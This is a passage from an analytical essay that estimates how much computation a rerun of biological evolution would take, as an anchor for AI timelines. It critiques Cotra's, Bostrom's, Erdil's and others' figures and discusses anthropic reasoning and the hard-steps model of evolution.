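Prices depend on markets and can change quickly, so energy is a better test of what is possible. A current AI chip performs about 10^12 FLOP per joule of electricity. At that rate, the rerun's 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules. People use about 6 × 10^20 joules a year from all sources, so the rerun would use as much energy as they do in about 170 million years. A one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest today, would run at 10^21 FLOP/s and finish in 3 trillion years. All the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply the energy in about 19,000 years, and the Sun's entire output would supply it in a little over four minutes.

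Chips will improve, but Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy conventional ones can use. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and today's chips use over 300 million times that for each operation. If future chips reached this limit and erased only one bit per operation, a rerun would take about six months of the world's present energy use. Erasing a more realistic 100 bits per operation would raise that to about 50 years. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less, but nobody has built one that can do large calculations.

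At one bit per operation, a civilisation that used energy at our rate could just about power one rerun if it devoted all its energy to the task for half a year and had the best conventional computers that physics allows.

### A computer the size of a planet

In his 2003 paper on whether we are living in a computer simulation, Bostrom quoted a rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. He put the computation needed to simulate every human mind in history at 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which such a computer could do in a millionth of a second or less. If one operation counts as one FLOP, a rerun of all animal evolution at 10^41 FLOP is at least 100,000 times larger, but it would still take only a tenth of a second. The computer could run about 300 million of them in a year.

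A rough heat calculation suggests that such a machine would be hard to build as a single solid planet. If it ran at room temperature and erased one bit per operation, 10^42 operations per second would give off 3 × 10^21 watts. A planet the size of Jupiter would have to be at nearly 1,000 kelvin, hot enough to glow, to radiate that much heat. The computer would have to erase far fewer bits or be spread over a much larger surface.

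A star's energy output sets a limit that does not depend on a particular computer design. If builders captured the Sun's whole output and ran room-temperature computers at the Landauer limit, erasing 100 bits per operation, they would get about 10^45 FLOP/s, enough for roughly ten thousand reruns per second. The same paper by Bostrom also mentions a far higher limit of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram of matter, which the physicist Seth Lloyd derived from quantum mechanics. A computer at that limit would have turned all its mass into energy, and nobody knows how to build one.

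These machines make a rerun look easy only if simple neurons are good enough. The next table compares 10^41 FLOP with some of the larger totals. The last three rows assume Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons and a billion years, so their totals are probably 10 to 100 times too high.

| Total for one rerun | Years of present world energy use, at 10^12 FLOP per joule | Time on the planet-sized computer |
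|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP (Cotra) | 1.7 × 10^8 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10^43 FLOP (one operation per synapse per second, high count) | 1.7 × 10^10 | 10 seconds |
| 3 × 10^44 FLOP (extremely simple neurons) | 5 × 10^11 | 5 minutes |
| 4 × 10^47 FLOP (Hodgkin-Huxley neurons) | 7 × 10^14 | 5 days |
| 4 × 10^51 FLOP (most detailed multicompartmental neurons) | 7 × 10^18 | 130 years |

In a century, the planet-sized computer could complete about thirty billion reruns at Cotra's level of detail, but not quite one at the most detailed level.

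## What do the brain-based estimates leave out?

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP and Shulman and Bostrom's larger totals count only the computation done by nervous systems. A rerun would also have to simulate bodies, their surroundings, and the genomes that carry changes from one generation to the next. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that their range leaves out bodies and surroundings. Cotra discusses surroundings only for AI systems trained by more ordinary methods. She believed that a program playing a video game takes roughly as much computation as the game itself, and she did not expect games to have to grow faster than the programs that play them, so she added nothing for the environment. If the same held for a rerun, her total would be too low by a factor of two, which is negligible here. Several critics think the factor could be far larger.

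### A world for 10^21 worms

Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that nobody can work out what an animal's neurons do without knowing what the animal senses. Similarly, a computer running AlphaGo has to keep track of the Go board as well as the program. Sempere was unsure how large a simulated world evolution would need, so he gave two widely separated examples. Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion weather-forecasting supercomputer runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and models only the atmosphere.

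Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt turned examples like these into totals in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, their 2023 review of the criticisms of Cotra's figure. Running the Minecraft computer throughout the history of animals takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Their high estimate, 4 × 10^29 FLOP, is based on the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. They describe the period as a billion years but multiply by 10^16 seconds, about a third of that. The slip hardly matters, because 4 × 10^29 is only four trillionths of 10^41. Even so, the high estimate is too high, since the Earth Simulator needed only 1,518 seconds to model a day of weather. At 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day, a billion years of weather would take about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

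But these totals pay for one computer, which 10^21 animals would have to share.

| Simulated surroundings | FLOP/s | Share of each of 10^21 animals | Total over 10^16 seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer that can run Minecraft | 5 × 10^11 | One operation every 63 years | 5 × 10^27 |
| The Earth Simulator | 4.1 × 10^13 | One operation every 9 months | 4 × 10^29 |
| The weather-forecasting supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | One operation every 4.6 hours | 6 × 10^32 |
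| 10^12 FLOP/s for every 100 square metres of Earth | 5 × 10^24 | 5,000 operations a second | 5 × 10^40 |
| A 10^11 FLOP/s graphics card for every animal | 10^32 | 10^11 operations a second | 10^48 |

Nearly every worm would live and die without the Minecraft computer calculating anything about its surroundings, so the added 5 × 10^27 FLOP is not a serious estimate of the computation needed to simulate a world.

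The last two rows follow a reader's reply to Sempere. The reader argued that if the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, using another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment wouldn't noticeably change the total. Spread over the planet's surface, that is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or a powerful graphics card for every 100 square metres. A smaller planet would do, and the computer could concentrate on places with animals. The reader conceded that giving every worm its own graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude, but didn't think the worms mattered much. Shared among ten billion human-sized creatures, the same amount of computation gives each one about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics.

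Almost all of the 10^25 FLOP/s comes from the worms. Ten billion human-sized animals is slightly more than today's human population, which has existed only very briefly. If worms matter to the rerun, it must simulate their surroundings too, and if they don't, most of the budget that makes the environment's computation look small should be removed.

Whether 4,000 or 5,000 FLOP/s is enough for a worm depends on how much of its surroundings the programmer includes. Suppose ten numbers describe the temperature, chemicals and obstacles near the worm, and the computer updates each number ten times a second, using 40 operations per update. That takes 4,000 FLOP/s. Including microbes would take far more. Earth has about a billion of them for every nematode, and using one operation per second on each would take 10^30 FLOP/s, or 10^46 FLOP in total. Treating the microbes as a concentration of food,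 like a chemical, would avoid nearly all of this computation, but the microbes could then not evolve.

Sempere was not convinced by the ten-metre squares. Animals and objects move between squares, so the computers would have to keep exchanging information, and a world simulated in detail only where there are animals has to stay consistent when they return. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post, suggested that an environment that adds 10 per cent to the computation is within the model's precision, one that needs as much computation as the neurons is concerning, a factor of ten is a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 is a disaster. By that standard, the squares are just short of concerning, while a card for every worm is closer to a disaster than to a mistake.

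If a full replay simulates every animal, the brain-based total already includes one part of each animal's environment, the brains of the predators, prey, parasites and rivals it meets.

### Bodies and genomes

In a review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin lists what a rerun would need besides neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the list:

- a complex environment that changes over time as Earth's did
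- a space of possible brain designs comparable to the one evolution explored
- a way of coupling the brains to the environment, by simulating the relevant parts of bodies, such as senses and limbs

Lin didn't think any of this would hold up progress towards transformative AI, because virtual-reality simulation was already so good. She did think simulating the environment could take a significant fraction of the computation in a rerun, but she didn't estimate how much.

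Counting cells gives a rough figure for the computation that bodies would add. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the number of animal cells alive today at about 1.3 × 10^26. The surveys above imply between 3 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 neurons, so there are roughly 80 to 430 animal cells for every neuron. If every cell took as much computation as a neuron, the total would rise by that factor. The ratio is uncertain because the cell count assumes that all animals have cells as heavy as human ones. The ratio is also much lower in the smallest animals. An adult *C. elegans* has 959 body cells, 302 of which are neurons, so its ratio is about three.

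A simulated muscle can follow a simple rule, so many of these cells don't need to be simulated individually. Immune systems are harder to simplify. One commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that simple organisms solve quite complex problems without neurons, using processes spread over many cells. An estimate that counts only neurons treats these processes as part of the environment.

Storing and copying genomes takes little computation. The *C. elegans* genome has about 100 million letters. Copying it once in a three-week life takes about 55 operations a second, about half a per cent of the 10,000 FLOP/s that Cotra allows for the worm's nervous system. Growing a body and a brain from the genome would take more, but none of these authors estimates how much.

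Lin's point about brain designs is different, because a larger space of designs doesn't increase the computation needed to simulate any single animal. She notes that brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, that their signals run both forwards and back, and that their wiring changes during life. She suggests measuring the whole space of designs and estimating the computation needed to search it, with trying every design as an upper limit. That limit would be too high to be useful, because there are about 10^24,000,000 programs as long as the one Baum saw in human DNA. Evolution tried only as many designs as there were organisms, and the count of animals already includes those with nervous systems. The real danger is that a programmer's artificial genome can't express the designs that evolution found, in which case the run could fail however much computation it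 had.

### Simulating every molecule

A blogger goes much further in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, proposing to simulate evolution at the level of molecules. He argues that counting only neurons makes sense for one person's lifetime, because the brain is what improves over a lifetime and its own activity improves it. Over evolutionary time, DNA is what improves. An animal's thoughts affect the future of its DNA only through its survival and reproduction, as its heartbeat and digestion do, so he sees no reason to count only neurons. He chooses the molecular level because DNA is a molecule.

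He multiplies four numbers:

- 10^28 atoms in a person
- 10^10 people
- 10^6 to allow for other life and the environment
- 10^16 seconds, at one operation per atom per second

The product is 10^60 FLOP. The post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, although its factors multiply to 10^44 atoms. Ahuja and Schmidt correct the total and suggest that it was a typing error, but the blogger's conclusion that evolution took about 10^30 times as much computation as Cotra estimated also follows from the wrong total. The correct multiple is 10^19.

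Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of 10^6 arbitrary. The 10^44 atoms weigh about 10^15 tonnes, several hundred times as much as all living things and about as much as the world's soil. The oceans weigh more than a thousand times as much, so simulating all the seawater too would push the total above 10^63 operations. As the blogger says, one operation per atom per second is far too low. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so even one operation per atom per step would give 10^75, and calculating how atoms affect their neighbours takes many more operations per step.

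No foreseeable computer could perform 10^60 operations in a practical amount of time. Even the planet-sized computer that Bostrom described would need about 30 billion years. The blogger doesn't expect AI developers ever to need that much computation, since they have human brains as a working example. He concludes only that people should be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive.

The argument that neurons have no special status is good, but it doesn't imply that a rerun of evolution must simulate every atom. Natural selection depends on whether an animal finds food, and most details of how its molecules moved don't affect that. The 10^60 figure is the computation needed to copy everything that happened, including the parts that had no effect on which animals survived.

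### Counting the sunlight

Another approach asks how much computation Earth had the energy to perform. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, treated the planet as a computer powered by the sun. By Ahuja and Schmidt's account, he started with 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space. Dividing one by the other gives about 10^47 bit erasures a year. He then reduced this for four reasons:

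- one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures (2 to 3 orders of magnitude)
- physical systems don't work at Landauer's limit (4 to 5)
- evolution does not use most of the energy (2 to 3)
- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 (2)

Together the reductions come to 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years, though his ranges give totals from 10^43 to 10^46.

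To get a tighter upper bound, Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain. They reasoned that a person does more computation per joule than results from the average joule of sunlight, most of which only warms rock, air and water. They report upper bounds of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body and 6 × 10^40 using the brain, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

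These numbers don't follow from the energy figure. At 4 × 10^24 joules a year, a billion years comes to 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, so that much energy would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the reported upper bound.

Ahuja and Schmidt don't mention any further reduction that would explain the gap. The equations in their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divide the energy by the energy needed for one FLOP. Working backwards from their results suggests that the table uses their best guesses for the body and brain, and their upper bound for Landauer's limit.

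| Method | Joules per operation | Reported total (FLOP) | Energy this implies (joules) | Total with 4 × 10^33 joules (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit at 3 kelvin | 2.9 × 10^-23 | 6.2 × 10^46 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^56 |
| Human body, at 2,000 kilocalories a day | 9.7 × 10^-14 | 1.8 × 10^37 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^46 |
| Human brain, at 20 watts | 2 × 10^-14 | 8.7 × 10^37 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^47 |

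All three results in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* fit an energy supply of about 1.7 × 10^24 joules, which Earth receives in about five months. The most likely explanation is that the calculation left out a factor of a billion, perhaps the number of years, but this is a guess, and a deliberate reduction that the paper didn't describe would give the same results. The paper's summary also recommends a best guess of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, which isn't in its table of results. The paper went online as a draft, with a warning that it might not be fully fact-checked.

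Once the missing factor is included, the brain method roughly agrees with Erdil's. According to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025), Landauer's limit implies that an ordinary 32-bit FLOP takes at least about 10^-19 joules. The brain uses about 200,000 times that much energy per FLOP, which is close to the factor of 10,000 to 100,000 that Erdil allowed for inefficiency. If evolution used only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy, as he assumed, the estimate falls from 2 × 10^47 to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45.

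Food gives a much tighter limit than sunlight. A gram of carbon in sugar stores about 40,000 joules, so the 200 billion tonnes of carbon that primary production takes up each year store about 8 × 10^21 joules. If animals get a tenth of that, they have had about 2.5 × 10^29 joules over 10^16 seconds. At the efficiency of a human body, that energy would support about 2.5 × 10^42 FLOP, which is within the range of 2 × 10^41 to 10^43 from counting synapses. The tenth is an assumption, and a worm's body may be much more or less efficient than a person's. Still, this estimate gives no reason to think the synapse counts are wildly wrong.

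None of this limits how much computation a rerun would take. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. The molecular estimate, for example, requires 10^15 times as many operations as Erdil thinks the planet had the energy to perform. Water molecules collide without erasing bits, but a computer that tracks the collisions has to calculate each one.

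### Reading all the DNA

Landenmark and colleagues counted the computation done inside cells. They estimated that all living things contain 5.3 × 10^37 pairs of DNA letters, with an uncertainty of about two-thirds either way. Plants have about two-thirds of this DNA, microbes without a cell nucleus have most of the rest, and animals have less than 1 per cent. Cells use DNA by transcribing it, or copying stretches of it into a related molecule, RNA. Landenmark's team used a speed of 30 letters a second and counted each letter copied as one operation.

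The paper's abstract gives a processing speed of more than 10^24 operations a second, but its full calculation gives 10^39, a thousand trillion times more. At the higher speed, 10^16 seconds of processing would come to 10^55 operations.

The 10^39 figure is a theoretical maximum that assumes cells are transcribing all their DNA. In well-fed *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, about a quarter of the genes are active, and Landenmark's team expects the share in nature to be much lower. The calculation also multiplies every letter of DNA by thirty letters a second, which is the speed of one copying enzyme. This wrongly gives each letter its own enzyme, when a single enzyme covers dozens of letters.

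The available energy also rules out the figure. Erdil's budget includes about 1.3 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which would leave roughly 10^-22 joules for each operation. That is less than the minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature, and cells use something like 10^-19 joules to copy each letter. If they used all the energy captured from sunlight for copying, they could copy about 2.5 × 10^33 letters a second.

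Even this lower figure is millions of times the 2 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP/s of all the world's nervous systems. That seems to support the Santa Fe Institute's claim that the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers, relative to the sunlight it receives, although copying one letter is a much simpler operation than multiplying two numbers. The comparison also doesn't show how much computation a rerun would take. A programmer who wants only a gene's effect on the animal can skip the copying, but modelling the chemistry could take thousands of FLOP or more per letter, because the computer would have to simulate the enzyme that copies it.

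### Would a simpler world do?

Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution already had a physically realistic world, while a programmer would have to use computation to simulate one. They doubt the programmer would need that realism, because they expect an artificial environment to work better than a copy of nature. Natural selection often rewards fast instinctive reactions or good eyesight, whereas a designed environment could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving.

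They also consider giving the simulated animals robot bodies in the real world, so that the environment would not have to be simulated, but reject this as far too expensive and slow. Robots large enough to see would have to live in real time, so repeating important steps in evolution might take millions of years, even if engineers could build robots that survive and reproduce in the wild.

A sceptic can reply that simple artificial worlds have mostly produced narrow abilities. Shulman and Bostrom themselves mention chess programs, which beat people but use methods that don't carry over easily to other tasks. Unlike nature's tests, a designed test also stays the same unless the designer changes it or lets the candidates compete with one another. Competition takes little computation to simulate, since the opponents can be copies of the program being trained, but those opponents are all of one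 kind, while an animal has to deal with a mixture of species.

Ahuja and Schmidt first spent about 15 hours trying to describe the least detailed environment that might still produce intelligence. One idea was to include only as much detail as human senses can pick up, but that would leave out microbes, which shaped human evolution. They also found no clear rule for how large the world should be. A smaller world would have fewer kinds of habitat and fewer organisms, and so fewer mutations. They gave up partly because an estimate based on a small, simplified world would depend on their guesses about what evolution could have done without, rather than on what evolution did.

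## Was evolution on Earth lucky?

Every total so far is based on the assumption that a rerun as large as Earth's history would also produce human-level intelligence. If Earth was lucky, most reruns of that size would produce nothing more intelligent than worms, fish and insects, and the programmer would have to keep trying.

Shulman and Bostrom contrast a case where evolution is easy, and most planets with life end up with something like us, with an extreme case where workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one living planet in 10^1000 does. In a big enough universe, intelligence would still evolve somewhere in the extreme case, and the people there would find that evolution had produced them, just as people in the easy case would. So nobody can tell which case they are in from the fact that they exist.

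Earth's history is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved have anyone to look back on how it happened. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it. Our planet has sonar, so it is probably not extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence did not evolve.

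*Observer selection effects* lists other coincidences that an intelligent species would find in its past, including a moon that steadies its planet, a giant planet that deflects comets, and a chemical accident that produced the first cells. Luck with moons and comets matters little for a rerun, because the programmer can keep the simulated planet steady and leave out comets. If the evolutionary search itself was lucky on Earth, a rerun would need more computation.

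### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about such effects, and they give different answers. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare them. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people and you know the set-up. You discover that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

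The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people exist, 10 if heads and 1,000 if tails, and each person gets a number, starting from 1. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone has a number from 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. Seeing a number from 1 to 10 therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

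The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. To apply it, you multiply the ordinary probability of each outcome by the number of people in your situation, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Before you see your number, there are ten people in your situation on heads and a thousand on tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. After you see it, there are ten either way, so heads and tails are equally likely.

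| Rule | Chance of heads before you see the number | Chance of heads after you see a number from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The SSA answer also depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, seeing your room number leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Under SIA the choice of class makes no difference, because counting more observers under a hypothesis raises its probability by exactly as much as the smaller share of them in your situation lowers it.

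### Easy and hard evolution under each rule

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. All such beings come from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens easily or only by rare luck. Someone who starts with even odds between the two possibilities therefore still has even odds after taking our existence into account.

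SSA does let us learn from anything that our existence did not guarantee. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent of planets with observers and that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, by the same arithmetic as the low room number.

Under SIA, our existence is nearly conclusive evidence that evolution is easy. An easy universe has about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us as a hard one, so our existence multiplies the odds of easy evolution by 10^1000. If all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, the odds would still be 10^976 to one in favor of easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is easy.

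Two facts keep SIA from favouring the easiest evolution imaginable. Earth was about 4.5 billion years old when we appeared, and if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would appear on a planet that old. We also see no aliens, although a common and ambitious species might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. Someone using SIA will usually explain the lack of aliens by a barrier that comes after intelligence, such as the impossibility of travelling between stars. If you give a probability of only 0.1 per cent to such a barrier with intelligence arising on nearly every planet, and otherwise think that intelligence arises on one planet in a billion, weighting by observers makes the barrier about a million times as likely as rare intelligence.

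Even so, Shulman and Bostrom find that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Reruns of one planet's history could therefore fail many times even if intelligence evolves as easily as SIA suggests.

SIA has consequences that many people reject. It requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. It can also turn a small suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near-certainty, because simulated people could greatly outnumber everyone else. Defenders of SIA accept these conclusions, but others distrust a rule that supports such strong claims about the universe before anyone has examined physical evidence such as fossils.

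### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the useful evidence comes from traits that our existence did not require. Complex learning in octopuses is an example, because only our own ancestors had to evolve it for us to exist. Biologists call the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages convergent evolution.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and nematodes and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate by sight.

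Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, are at least as impressive. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and deceive one another to protect their food stores. Elephants, which last shared an ancestor with us about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors. According to one review, they are comparable to apes other than humans.

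Complex learning was probably not hard to evolve once simple worms existed, because it evolved independently several times on Earth. Our own ancestors must have evolved it, however improbable it was, or we would not be here. But if it evolved on only one planet in a million, the chance of a second, independent appearance on the same planet would also be roughly one in a million. Biologists make the same inference about eyes that form images, which have evolved perhaps 40 times.

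The words "given the worm" matter because the separate lineages may have shared some luck. As far as anyone knows, nervous systems evolved only once, so their evolution could have been arbitrarily improbable. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Shulman and Bostrom compare this possibility to the evolution of eyes. Human, octopus and fruit fly eyes look very different, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

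Shared luck could also be more recent. If large-brained mammals and birds could evolve only after an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, then crows and elephants owe their intelligence to the same accident as we do. That explanation works less well for octopuses, which never competed with dinosaurs on land.

Another worry is that these brains may, like chess programs, work by methods that don't extend to human-level intelligence. In that case, the ease of evolving an octopus would show little about the ease of evolving a person.

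No other species has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution provides no evidence about how hard the final stage of its evolution was. But the absence of a second such species isn't strong evidence that this stage was hard. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user, and Shulman and Bostrom count all other hominids among the species we drove to extinction. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

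Shulman concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a simple worm
- there is a hard step between crows or octopuses and people
- the worm's nervous system was unusually easy to extend, and we find it in our past because we could not exist without it

If a programmer started from a copy of a worm's nervous system, the copy would include whatever luck the worm's evolution had, so only a hard step after the worm would make the rerun much larger.

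### Five locks in an hour

The dates of evolutionary events are another kind of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth and that the Sun will last about 10 billion. The first period depends on biology and the second on nuclear physics, so he saw no reason for them to be within a factor of two of each other.

Carter considered how long evolution typically takes to produce intelligence. If it took much less than the Sun's lifetime, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took almost exactly as long, that would be an unexplained coincidence. So he concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that on most planets the star's life ends before intelligence appears. On the few where it does appear, it will probably appear late in the star's life.

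He suggested that evolution had to pass a few hard steps, transitions so unlikely that the expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom quote a story about locks that the economist Robin Hanson used to explain how such steps look afterwards. Someone has to open five combination locks by trial and error, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, you could tell the locks apart by how long each one took. Suppose instead that everyone who tries has one hour to open all five, and you only hear from people who succeed. In a typical success, the first two locks open within minutes. The other three take roughly a quarter of an hour each, although the hardest of them is a hundred times harder than the easiest.

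A very hard lock is almost equally likely to open in any minute. The 100-hour lock has about a one in 6,000 chance of opening in the first minute, and about the same chance in the sixtieth. Among people who opened it within the hour, the opening times are therefore spread almost evenly across the hour. When three hard locks all open within the hour, their opening times are like three darts that land at random along a line. On average, the darts divide the line into four equal parts, which are the waits for each of the three locks and the time left over at the end.

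If *n* hard steps occur in a habitable window of length *T*, the average gap between them is *T* / (*n* + 1), and the average time left after the last step is the same. We can therefore estimate *n* from the time Earth has left. The oceans formed about 4.3 billion years ago, and the brightening Sun will make the planet too hot for complex life in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. The whole window is thus 5.1 to 5.6 billion years, which is 4.3 to 6.4 times the time remaining. This ratio estimates *n* + 1, so the estimate for *n* is between three and five.

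Published estimates of the number of hard steps vary more than that. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) traces how the estimates rose as scientists came to expect a shorter habitable future for Earth. Carter first estimated one or two, because he assumed that life could last as long as the Sun. Watson later found that four fitted best, Carter raised his estimate to five or six, and Waltham showed that as many as 12 fell within a 95 per cent confidence interval.

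Among planets where all *n* steps finish within the window, the chance that they finish by a given fraction of it is that fraction raised to the power *n*. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through. With seven steps, 0.8^7 or 21 per cent of successful planets would finish this early, the figure Hanson obtained. With 12 steps the share is 7 per cent, and with a hundred it is about two in ten billion. Earth could have been extremely lucky a few times, but we can rule out that evolution here got through hundreds of improbable steps by luck.

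This bound assumes that evolution never has to repeat a step it has passed. If catastrophes sometimes wiped out the organisms that had made a breakthrough, successful planets would tend to be those that completed the later steps quickly, and the model would count too few steps. Shulman and Bostrom think that longer periods, which give the steps more chances to occur, largely offset this at plausible rates of catastrophe. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022) argues that the risk of catastrophe can even make improbable transitions happen sooner.

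### How hard were the steps?

The spacing of the steps is evidence of how many there were, but it gives almost no evidence of how hard they were. On planets where evolution completes every step, a step expected to take ten times as long as the planet stays habitable would typically happen at about the same time as one expected to take 10^100 times as long.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the difficulty of four transitions: the origin of life, the first complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For the expected time of each, their prior gave equal probability to every order of magnitude, starting from about five minutes, roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide. They then calculated how well each set of expected times fitted the known dates. Because nobody would exist to observe a failure, they divided the result by the chance that all four transitions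 would finish before the Earth became uninhabitable.

"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" concludes that the expected times for key evolutionary transitions probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, so intelligent life is exceptionally rare. It gives a substantial probability that intelligent life arises on fewer than one in 10^24 habitable planets, in which case we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

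The longer the times the prior allows, the more extreme this answer becomes. As a step's expected time grows, the fit to the dates levels off above zero, so the dates can't rule out even extremely long times. If the prior extends to 10^100 billion years, most of the probability ends up on enormous times, whatever the fossil dates are.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use examples from chemistry to defend a high upper limit on how long evolutionary steps might take. A protein made of 300 units can in principle fold into more than 10^285 shapes, far too many to try at random. Real proteins fold in seconds because natural selection has favoured ones that do so reliably, but there was no selection before life began. This is a good reason to take very long times seriously for the origin of life, but a weaker one for the evolution of intelligence, where selection was already at work. They do suggest,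 though, that language might have needed a rare combination of genes that were useless separately.

Dividing by the chance of success also assumes SSA. Under SIA, universes with easier steps contain more observers, which cancels the division. An expected time ten times longer for a hard step would then be about ten times less probable, so most of the probability would fall on times close to those evolution actually took.

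Their model predicts that planets around the small red stars called M dwarfs are uninhabitable, which astronomers could test. M dwarfs make up about three-quarters of stars and last far longer than the Sun. With four hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would be up to 10,000 times as likely to produce intelligence. If planets around M dwarfs could support life throughout those stars' lives, nearly all observers would live there, and it would be odd that we do not.

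### Did Earth just have to wait?

Carter's argument assumes that evolution was slow because it depended on unlikely events. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, the early Earth's surface could not support humans, and probably could not support some of the transitions that led to us, such as complex cells and animals. Each became possible when the environment changed, for example when enough oxygen had built up, and humans evolved late because the conditions we need developed late. Carter also assumed that the pace of evolution was independent of the Sun's lifetime, which would then be false.

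They also question whether the steps on the usual lists were as improbable as they look. They compared eight published lists and found that all of them included the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*, and six included complex cells. Transitions are listed mainly because they seem to have happened only once. But a trait can look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler pointed out this danger in 1986 when they drew up a list of ten transitions.

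Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but not to have refuted it. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes one possible test. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find planets with the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had, from its early history to the present.

Watson, who had earlier favoured four hard steps, answered in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025). He grants that a slowly changing environment could explain our late arrival, and so could a long chain of innovations that each take time but follow one another predictably. He still finds hard steps attractive, partly because they are the simplest explanation for the absence of aliens. If intelligence evolved wherever a planet had time to become suitable, he would expect to see more of it.

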